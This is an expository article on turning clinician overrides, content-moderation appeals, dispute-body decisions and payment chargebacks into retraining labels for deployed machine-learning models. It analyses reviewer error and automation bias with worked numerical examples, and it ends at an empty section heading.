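# Using Overrides and Appeal Outcomes as Retraining Labels for Deployed Models

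## How a contested decision becomes a training label

Many organisations use machine-learning models to make or recommend decisions about individual cases, such as whether a scan shows signs of cancer, whether a post breaks a platform's rules or whether a card payment is fraudulent. These models learn from examples that pair the facts of a case with a label, which is the answer the developers want. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Once the model is in use, people sometimes disagree with it. A doctor may act against its recommendation (an override), the author of a removed post may ask for a second look (an appeal), or a cardholder may dispute a payment that the model let through. When a recorded human decision replaces or reverses the model's output, the organisation can use this correction as a label in the training data for the next version.

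A correction label is a training label based on a correction or the absence of one. Absence counts because most decisions go unchallenged, and a developer who trains on them must still label them. The true label is the answer that the later outcome, or a careful, independent review with full information, would give. The two labels often agree, but the process doesn't guarantee that they will.

### From decision to label

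Moscow's health department has tested AI products on the city's radiology network since 2020. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows one that reads mammograms before the radiologist does. The model marks suspicious regions and gives each breast a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest probability of cancer. If the score is high but the radiologist sees only normal tissue, the radiologist reports no pathology and clicks a button to disagree with the AI. The hospital's systems then hold the image, the score, the click and the radiologist's conclusion. A developer can label the image "without pathology", add it to the training set and train a new version of the model.

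Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. A user whose post is deleted receives a notice and can ask for another review. According to Meta's *Appealed content* (2022), the post stays down if the reviewer agrees with the removal. If the reviewer disagrees, a second reviewer makes the final decision, so the post is restored only if both reviewers disagree with the removal.

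The database usually records the outcome of an appeal as a short code. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, a transparency page from the company behind Tumblr, sorts appeals by users into approved (3,488), rejected (3,935) and duplicate (865). TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, notes that platforms may judge an appeal under a newer policy than the one in force at the removal, and this change may not be visible from the code. If the appeal succeeds, the developer changes the post's label from "violating" to "allowed" and retrains the model.

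With card payments, the contested decision is often an approval. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those at 75 or above (*Transaction risk prevention*). A payment that scores 23 would therefore go through. If the cardholder later doesn't recognise the charge, they can dispute it with the bank, which may return the money through a chargeback. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that a payment is usually labelled as fraud when the cardholder requests a chargeback, with a delay of nearly a month. The label then changes from "genuine" to "fraud". A merchant who spots the problem sooner can refund the payment and mark it as fraudulent, and Stripe also uses those reports as feedback for its models.

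### Why teams use corrections

True labels often arrive late, and some never do. The radiologists who prepared the Moscow test images could consult biopsies from the 12 months after each mammogram, but that is too long to wait when a model is updated monthly. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes the same problem in online shopping, where a model that waits for chargebacks misses the most recent fraud patterns. Some cardholders never notice the fraud. For a removed post, there may be no later event to wait for, only somebody's judgement of what the rules mean.

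Expert labelling is the obvious alternative, but it takes a lot of expert time. In Moscow an expert reviewed 20 randomly chosen studies a month in 2021 and, once the testing organisation had more resources, 80 a month in 2022. The total was 1,160 of the 593,261 studies that the model processed, or about 0.2%. Over the project, 33 radiologists volunteered 8,406 feedback responses during their ordinary work. A click gives a developer much less information than a full expert review, but it takes almost no effort to collect.

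Corrections also help a model keep up with change. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), a fraud system raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and investigators label the payments behind them. One classifier trains on this recent feedback and another on the labels that arrive late. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each classifier contributes to the final score. The recent feedback matters most when fraudsters change their methods.

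Appeals are also useful for finding mistakes. TSPA observes that people who appeal usually sincerely believe they broke no rule, so appeals lean towards decisions that users think are wrong. But the resulting labels are selective, since they exist only for cases that someone chose to appeal.

### Notation

Six symbols are enough to describe the whole process.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of a removed post |
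|---|---|---|
| X | Features: the information the model receives | Text, images, account history |
| D | Model decision | 1 = remove, 0 = leave up |
| Y | True label | 1 = breaks the rules, 0 = does not |
| C | Contested | 1 = someone challenges the decision, 0 = nobody does |
| R | Review result | 1 = violation, 0 = no violation, blank = no review |
| T | Training label used | The label in the next training set |

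The simplest labelling rule takes the reviewer's answer where there is one and the model's own answer everywhere else:

T = R if C = 1, and T = D if C = 0.

This assumes that every contested case receives a review. A more cautious developer might keep only the reviewed cases and discard the rest. Either way, training then looks for the model f that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ × loss(f(Xᵢ), Tᵢ)

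Here i runs over the training cases, the loss is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label, and wᵢ is the weight of case i, normally 1. The sum does not include Y, so the model learns to predict T even where T differs from Y, and the loss does not show the difference.

### Ways a correction can enter an update

Changing T is only one option. *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) classifies the options by type of feedback and type of update. Feedback can concern particular cases (observation feedback) or general properties of the model (domain feedback). The developer can respond by changing the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space, which is the set of models that training may choose from.

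| | Dataset | Loss function | Parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation feedback** | Add, relabel or reweight cases; record what experts do | Use error costs or explanations for particular cases; infer a constraint from judgements | Add or remove features |
| **Domain feedback** | Transform or generate data; label data by a rule | Add a stated constraint, such as fairness | Edit the model directly; restrict its complexity |

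An override or reversal is observation feedback because it concerns one case. It can become domain feedback when someone generalises from it. The online gaming company Roblox (2024) reports that moderators who handle appeals can flag whole types of case on which its system needs more training.

The simplest use is relabelling, where the post stays in the dataset and T changes from 1 to 0. The developer can also raise the case's weight. With wᵢ = 5, one corrected post affects training as much as five ordinary posts with the same content and label. This makes the model respond faster to rare corrections, including mistaken ones.

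A preference pair suits models that write text or rank options, where there may be no single right answer. If a clinician rewrites a model's draft summary, the developer can store both versions and mark the clinician's as better. A common loss is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the model's score for the preferred version, s₂ is its score for the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss pushes s₁ above s₂. Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their taxonomy, but they include a related method in which experts judge whether two people should receive the same treatment and the developer turns those judgements into a constraint on the loss.

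Developers can also use corrections to adjust how heavily training penalizes each type of error. If reviews show that wrongful removals do more harm than the developers assumed, they can increase the penalty for removing an acceptable post. Unlike relabeling one post, this affects how the model treats every case, contested or not.

Two other responses need no retraining. One is to move the threshold, the score above which the system acts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta changed the threshold as a matter of company policy, but a run of successful appeals could prompt the same adjustment. A higher threshold leaves up some acceptable posts that the system would otherwise have removed, but also some violating ones.

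A reversed decision can also be used to correct a list. Besides using classifiers, Meta removes new content that matches, or nearly matches, content already found to violate its rules. If the original finding was a mistake, retraining the classifier will not stop the copies from being removed; someone has to delete the entry from the matching list. Similarly, when a merchant marks a refund as fraudulent, Stripe adds the customer's email address and card fingerprint to a block list, and a merchant can add a wrongly blocked customer to an allow list.

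### Documented practice

Public accounts often describe how corrections were collected in more detail than how they were used. In the Moscow project, for example, radiologists agreed with the model in 6,661 responses (79.2%) and disagreed in 1,745 (20.8%), and the project forwarded this feedback to the developer. The developer retrained the model more than once, with larger training sets and new architectures, and added a class for fibrocystic changes at radiologists' request. But Vasilev and colleagues do not report that any agree or disagree click became a training label, and they treat the feedback as a recommendation because a radiologist's view is subjective. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random case with pathology above a random case without, rose from 0.73 to 0.91 on a test set of 100 studies. We can't attribute that gain to the clicks because the developer made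 so many changes together.

*Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* (White, Demirer and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct way to collect retraining labels, designed by a team at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. The team tested a model that finds small implanted devices, such as leadless pacemakers, on chest X-rays before a patient enters an MRI scanner. The radiologist accepts a correct answer with a click, corrects a wrong one using a drop-down list, and rejects a false detection by ignoring it. The software logs these responses for future retraining.

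The team had already retrained the model once, before deployment, using separate expert annotations. A trial on X-rays from 150 patients turned up nine devices of three types that the original nine-class model had never seen. An expert labelled the trial images by hand without seeing the model's answers, and the team added these and further examples to train a 12-class version. In a later trial, this version correctly identified 13 of 14 devices of the new types. The team planned to retrain on the logged clicks but had not yet done so.

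Roblox is the clearest case of a company training a model on corrections. Roblox (2025) states that when an appeal overturns a moderation decision, "that example becomes part of our dataset". Other sources of data include abuse reports, synthetic examples and a "golden set" that policy experts choose by hand. The company does not say how many training examples come from appeals or how much they improve the model.

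At Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, the idea is still a proposal. In the open task *Retrain revert risk models on a regular basis* (2023), staff discuss letting editors report good edits that an automatic tool has wrongly undone, then retraining the model on those reports, perhaps weekly. The reports would carry extra weight, and those from administrators possibly more.

### The running example

In this invented example, a moderation model removes 10,000 posts in one month, half from users in group A and half from users in group B. The groups might be two language communities on the same platform. The model's removals are equally accurate for both, but users in the two groups appeal at different rates.

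| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed (D = 1) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong removals (Y = 0) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right removals (Y = 1) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Contest rate for wrong removals | 50% | 5% |
| Contest rate for right removals | 10% | 1% |
| Reviewer error, in each direction | 10% | 10% |

Reviewers examine every appeal. They uphold 10% of the contested removals that were wrong and reverse 10% of those that were right. The platform then labels all 10,000 posts by the simple rule above, so an uncontested removal enters the next training set as a violation. The example excludes posts that the model left up, so it specifies the share of removals that are wrong (20% in each group) but not the false positive rate, which is the share of all non-violating posts that were removed.

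## What a correction can tell a model

### The case for learning from corrections

Corrections concentrate on the model's errors. In the running example, 20% of the 10,000 removals are wrong, so a developer who checked removals at random would have to read about five to find one mistake. Users appeal 990 removals, of which 550 (56%) are wrong. Reviewers reverse 539 of the appealed removals, and 495 of those removals (92%) are wrong. The review is already paid for as part of the appeals process, so using the result as a label costs little extra.

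People who make corrections also often know things the model doesn't. The author of a post knows what a slang word meant in that conversation. A doctor may have just learned from a patient that the patient stopped taking a medicine weeks ago.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest version of this argument for medicine. It cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper proposes training on these overrides, whereas hospitals usually treat them as a sign of poor alerts or tired staff and try to reduce them. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the two options form a preference pair. The clinician is an expert, and the patient's later health can be used to check the choice.

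By one estimate, a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Fifty such clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 responses in six months. These figures are illustrative and include acceptances as well as overrides.

### The Colombian police cartoon

A correction can clearly identify a mistake and still fail to fix it. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on the comment in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

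Meta's matching lists, which it calls banks, store each image as a string of data called a hash. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so this safeguard evidently failed.

In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the comment, the system found a match and Meta removed the comment. The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to its policy on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both reasons were wrong.

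The system had removed other copies of the cartoon too. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times (98%). The successful appeals helped trigger an automatic alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the comment. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then took it out, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

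Each successful appeal restored one post but left the bank entry in place, so the system could go on removing new copies. The 210 reversals would also have made poor training data because they were all judgements of the same picture, and would have taught a classifier much more about that picture than about political satire in general. The five failed appeals, apparently including this user's, would have added the same picture with the opposite label.

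Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, sets out the company's response. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". The breaker pauses a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they are a reasonable share of all appeals against it, so that staff can review it again. Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying that one component gives an incomplete picture of the whole system.

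With the circuit breaker, successful appeals prompt a review in which a person decides what went wrong. A developer who uses the same appeals as labels skips that review and has to assume that each reversal was due to a mistake by the model.

### Why a clinician overrides

Singh and colleagues give the example of a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The log records the rejected recommendation and the referral, but not which of five possible kinds of reason the clinician had.

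| Type of override | Why the clinician acts differently | Example | Update it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient reports not taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | Add the missing information to the model's inputs |
| **Judgement** | Has the same information but disagrees | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium level is 5.6 | Train the recommendation model on the clinician's choice |
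| **Workflow** | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | None: leave the override out of the preference data |
| **Protocol** | Must follow a rule of the institution | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the treatment | Add the rule to the model's information about the setting |
| **Capability** | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient to avoid risk | Update the estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps offer support |

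Only a judgement override is direct evidence that the model ranked the options wrongly. A context override may also lead to a better decision for the patient, but changing the label won't supply the information missing from the chart. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts and 30 of them have stopped taking their medicine. If clinicians override the model for those 30, the training set contains 100 identical inputs, 70 with one label and 30 with another. The model can learn that about 30% of such patients need something different, but not which ones until someone adds the missing fact to the chart.

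Payment can also influence the choice. When insurers pay for each service, a referral brings in money and the clinician is not penalised for the delay in treatment, but the same delay may cost the organisation money under a contract that rewards patients' results. Singh and colleagues therefore include the type of contract among the model's inputs.

Clinicians rarely record which of the five reasons applied, so the framework has to infer it. A clinician who keeps the drug but changes the dose probably did so because of context or judgement. A completely different plan is more likely to reflect a protocol or a lack of skill. The clinician's history and a comparison with colleagues also help. If 85% of highly skilled clinicians accept a recommendation, one person's repeated refusals may have more to do with skill than with the recommendation. The software can also prompt the clinician for a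 reason. Because these clues often conflict, Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that gives each override a probability for each reason.

### Weighting a choice by skill

The framework then gives more weight to choices by skilled clinicians. Let r be the model's recommendation and a′ the clinician's alternative. R(r) and R(a′) stand for how good each action really is for this patient under this contract. The probability that the clinician prefers the alternative is:

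P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1, β₀ and β₁ are positive constants, and σ is the function in the preference loss described earlier. The clinician nearly always picks the better action when β is large. Because σ(0) = 0.5, the choice is close to a coin toss when β is close to zero.

For illustration, suppose that β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 2.5 and the recommendation is one unit better than the alternative. A clinician with κ = 0.2 has β = 1 and wrongly prefers the alternative 27% of the time, compared with 5% for a clinician with κ = 1 and β = 3. Training also multiplies each choice's contribution by β, so the more skilled clinician's choices count three times as much. Without such a weight, the model might stop making correct but difficult recommendations because many clinicians aren't ready to follow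 them, a failure that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

The skill scores come from the same data. The system first holds the recommendation model fixed and gives a high skill score, κ, to clinicians whose choices the model predicts well. It then holds the scores fixed, retrains the model and repeats both steps. This is circular, since a clinician who disagrees with the model for good reasons may receive a lower score and lose influence over the next version.

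Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes, which they keep out of the training objective. This check is difficult because, if clinicians refer their sickest patients, those patients may do worse however good the referral was. The developer therefore needs methods that separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the illness's severity. The weighting can also amplify a bad habit if the most skilled clinicians share it.

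Another limitation of the formula is that it treats low skill as randomness. Because β is always above zero, even the least skilled clinician should pick the worse action less than half the time. Yet in one of the paper's illustrations, early-career nurse practitioners reject a recommendation 80% of the time, although it is right in about 85% of cases. The formula has no term for a consistent bias, such as avoiding an unfamiliar drug. Giving these clinicians' overrides less weight reduces their effect on the model but doesn't explain them.

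The paper contains no test of the framework's predictions. Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a single live deployment, and they write that validation is under way. Developers who handle override data can already use the five types as a checklist, but the proposed weighting formula still needs evidence.

### Why an appeal succeeds

An appeal can also succeed for several reasons, sometimes without anyone having looked at the content. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent, certified body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whatever the result.

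Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of them. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these totals:

| Decision | Number | Share |
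|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user, after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all 10,285 decisions and 59% of those where the Centre saw the content. Only the 59% reflects a judgment about the content, and it is not an error rate for the platforms' models, because users chose which platform decisions to dispute and people made some of those decisions.

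The difference is especially large for suspended accounts. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, more than 90% of decisions on suspensions went against the platform, many of them by default. In the year to March 2026, the Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and users won 35% of those. The cases with content may differ from the rest, so 35% is a weak guide to suspensions in general. Even so, a developer who used the decisions behind the 90% figure as labels would mostly be training the model on the effects of missing content.

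Administrative changes greatly affect the number of default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe made 110 decisions in July 2025 and 818 in August, when it began to issue default decisions. According to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026. The European Commission's external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) lists the exchange of case information as one of five main problem areas.

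In the 12 months to September 2026, users won 74% of the disputes in which the Centre saw the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 of these decisions. The Centre had recently started accepting disputes about scams, and it found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left reported scams online. Without those cases, users would still have won roughly 71% of disputes, so scams explain only a little of the rise from 59%. The rise could reflect worse moderation, a different selection of disputes or a change in how the Centre judges them.

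Other dispute bodies have the same difficulty. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on User Rights, a Berlin body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In cases about restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, it made 66% of its decisions on the basis of missing information.

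Platforms can also concede before the dispute body rules. This happened in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, with more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The platform may have found a mistake, decided to be lenient, or decided that one post wasn't worth an argument. A developer can't tell which unless someone records the reason.

When reviewers do examine the content, they may reverse a decision because of an exception to a rule. In March 2025 a user in Poland disputed Facebook's removal of a picture of someone checking himself for testicular cancer. The picture contained nudity, which Meta allows in images of self-examination for disease, and the Centre recommended restoring it with a warning screen. A nudity classifier had correctly detected the nudity but missed the medical purpose. The label "allowed" leaves out both that purpose and the warning screen. If the developer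 adds the picture to the training set with only that label, the model may become more likely to allow nudity in general.

Some decisions depend on broader values. A user in France asked for the removal of a post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta had found no violation. The Centre disagreed, relying on Meta's stated reasons for its hateful conduct policy and on the company's principles of voice, dignity and safety. Another careful reviewer could read the same principles differently, and in such cases the true label is hard to determine.

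This case also shows why the record has to include the original decision, since a single code for "overturned" would mix two opposite corrections. A successful appeal against a removal changes the label from "violating" to "allowed", while a successful complaint about a post that the platform left up changes it from "allowed" to "violating". In the year to March 2026, the Centre reviewed content in nearly 600 disputes about removals and more than 2,100 about posts left up.

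Finally, the platform may not follow the dispute body's decision, which is not binding. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% on TikTok and about 13% on Meta's platforms. Labels based on a post's final status will therefore often differ from labels based on the dispute body's decision.

### Does a correction mean the model was wrong?

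Before concluding that the model was wrong, a developer has to know that the model made the decision, so the log needs to show which part of the system acted. In the cartoon case, a person put the image in the bank and a matching system found the copies. The 210 successful appeals were evidence about the bank entry, and a classifier trained to detect criminal organisations may never have scored the image.

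Somebody must also have judged the case. Suppose the platform in the running example can't retrieve the posts in 270 of the 990 appeals and restores them all by default. If these cases are typical, 150 of the removals were wrong and 120 were right. Reviewers examine the other 720 and reverse 392, of which 360 were wrong removals. The platform now has 662 reversals, and 77% of them reflect mistakes, down from 92%. If the developer leaves out the default restorations, the share returns to 92%, but only 392 labels remain.

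A model may predict whether a post breaks a rule, while the reviewer decides what should happen to it. The reviewer might agree that the post broke the rule and restore it anyway because the penalty seems harsh. The rule may also have changed since the removal, as TSPA's guide to appeals points out, so the model could have been right at the time. The new label is still useful for training the next version, which will have to apply the new rule, but the labels on older, similar posts are now outdated and need rechecking.

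The reviewer may have had more information than the model. If so, the model's answer can be wrong for the patient or post even if it was the best answer available from the model's inputs. Retraining on the corrected label helps only if the developer can also give the model the information that led to the correction.

The reviewer must also be right, and reviewers make mistakes too.

A correction that passes all these tests shows that the model made an error, but it may not contain the right answer. If a clinician rejects a recommendation and the software doesn't record what they did next, the developer learns only that the recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues recommend linking each rejection to the clinician's next action for the same patient.

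Acceptance is no easier to interpret. One clinician in the heart failure example accepts 95% of all recommendations without much thought. Her agreement is almost no evidence that a particular recommendation is good, but a simple training rule would count it as an endorsement.

### Which records to use

Developers can sort their records before training by asking who reviewed the case, what they saw and why they decided as they did.

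| Treatment | Appeals and disputes | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Use as a label** | Decisions for either side after a review of the content, under the current rule | Judgement overrides with the alternative action on record |
| **Use only with a reason code** | Policy exceptions, changed rules, early concessions by the platform, reversals with no stated ground | Context, protocol and capability overrides; rejections with no stated reason |
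| **Drop from the model's training labels** | Default decisions, acts of leniency, duplicate appeals | Workflow overrides |

The "use" row includes appeals that the user lost, because a reviewer who examines a post and upholds its removal has also provided a label. A training set made only of reversals would omit these labels. Repeated appeals about one image need grouping, so that 210 copies of a cartoon don't count as 210 separate training examples.

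A developer can use a reason code to decide which update to make. If the code is "medical exception", they can add information about an image's purpose or train a separate model to recognise the exception. If it is "clinic protocol", they can add the protocol to the model's inputs. They can send a reversal without a code back to a reviewer, or keep it out of the training set until someone has time to check it.

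The list of codes has to be short. Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of extra input is too much when a clinician handles dozens of recommendations an hour, and suggest responses that take one or two clicks. For appeals, five codes would cover most of the cases above: no violation, exception applies, rule changed, penalty lifted and content unavailable. People in a hurry may still pick the top option, and Singh and colleagues treat the stated reason itself as a noisy label.

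The record should also show who or what produced the label. Some clinical models now learn from the scores of another AI model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes mixed schemes in which AI labels the easier cases and clinicians label the difficult ones. It makes such schemes conditional on recording the source of every label and including the AI-labelled cases in random audits.

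Records that don't work as labels can still have other uses. A run of workflow overrides may show that a clinic is short of staff, and capability overrides may show where clinicians need training. A large number of defaults shows that a platform can't find or won't share the content it has acted on, a problem retraining won't solve.

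## Reviewer error in corrected labels

A review is a fallible measurement of the true label. The reviewer may reverse a correct decision or uphold a wrong one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors overcorrection and undercorrection. One often rises as the other falls, so a developer needs a separate rate for each.

### The two error rates

For removed posts, the two rates are:

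a = P(R = 0 | Y = 1), the share of right removals that reviewers reverse

b = P(R = 1 | Y = 0), the share of wrong removals that reviewers uphold

Let p be the share of reviewed removals that are wrong. Reviewers reverse most of these and also some of the right ones:

Observed reversal rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

In the running example, a and b are both 0.1. Of the 990 contested removals, 550 are wrong, so p is 0.556 and the formula gives a reversal rate of 0.544, or 539 reversals. Suppose the same reviewers examine 1,000 random removals, of which 20% are wrong.

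| | 990 contested removals | 1,000 random removals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and reversed | 495 | 180 |
| Right, but reversed | 44 | 80 |
| Wrong, but upheld | 55 | 20 |
| Right, and upheld | 396 | 720 |
| **Share of "reversed" labels that are right** | 91.8% | 69.2% |
| **Share of "upheld" labels that are right** | 87.8% | 97.3% |

The reviewers are equally careful in both columns, but the random sample has four correct removals for every wrong one. A 10% error rate on the correct removals therefore produces 80 mistaken reversals, compared with 180 correct reversals. The quality of a correction label depends on who appealed as well as on who reviewed the appeal.

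The reversal rate also differs from the model's error rate. In the random sample, reviewers reverse 26% of removals, although only 20% are wrong. A developer who knows a and b can rearrange the formula to estimate p.

The example keeps a and b the same in both samples, which may be too simple. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Dr. Wolfe points out that people searching for disease miss more cases as the disease becomes rarer. Reviewers who rarely see a wrong removal might likewise uphold more of them.

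### Random and systematic error

Some reviewer errors are random, as when a tired moderator clicks the wrong button but labels the next similar post correctly. Suppose reviewers uphold the removal of 10% of acceptable posts of a certain kind, with no pattern to their mistakes. As the number of reviewed posts grows, the model's estimate of the probability that such a post breaks the rules settles near 10%. The estimate should be zero, but it is still far below a removal threshold of, say, 50%.

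Other errors are systematic. If reviewers misunderstand a dialect and uphold the removal of 70% of the acceptable posts written in it, the model's estimated probability that such a post breaks the rules settles near 70%, and the model removes these posts. Ten times as much data with the same bias would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. In one table the AI's figure was right for a technical reason that few people knew, and only 21% of participants accepted it. If five such people voted on that table independently,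 the majority would be wrong about 93% of the time. If each person instead had a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Reviewers' training and background can also bias their labels in a consistent direction. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups were trained. Adding more amateurs wouldn't close that gap.

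### Seeing the model's answer first

Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that people make more systematic errors when they check a machine's suggestions, and more random ones when they label from scratch. A likely reason is anchoring, which pulls reviewers towards the model's answer, so they uphold more of its mistakes. Their errors therefore occur in the cases where the developer most needs a correction.

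In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The system suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
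|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the system was simulated. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

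Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the harm separately by including an unaided reading. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it, so b rose from 29% to 61%.

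The AI's false alarms had no such effect. In 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly judged healthy rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. A developer who trained on corrections from these readers would get better information about false alarms than about missed cancers.

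Having radiologists form their own opinion before seeing an AI's advice gave little protection against wrong advice in an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, because the radiologists could still change their minds. The experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, involved six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

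Both figures fell by about half when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the parts of the image the AI relied on. But they always used the heatmaps in their last session, on mammograms they had read before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't reliably reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Half of Pesapane's cases were cancers and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed product would be, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in screening.

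Anchoring can also shift an answer without replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. One way to measure the pull is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

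The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with Pesapane's 36%.

People who label text are also more likely to choose a label when they see that a model has suggested it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccines, with five people reading each excerpt. When they did not see the suggestions of the language model GPT-4, 40% of the labels it suggested had majority support among the five readers. When they saw the suggestions, 81% to 87% did, depending on how the screen displayed them.

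GPT-4 also appeared to perform much better when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels. The same suggestions had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

### Time, skill and incentives

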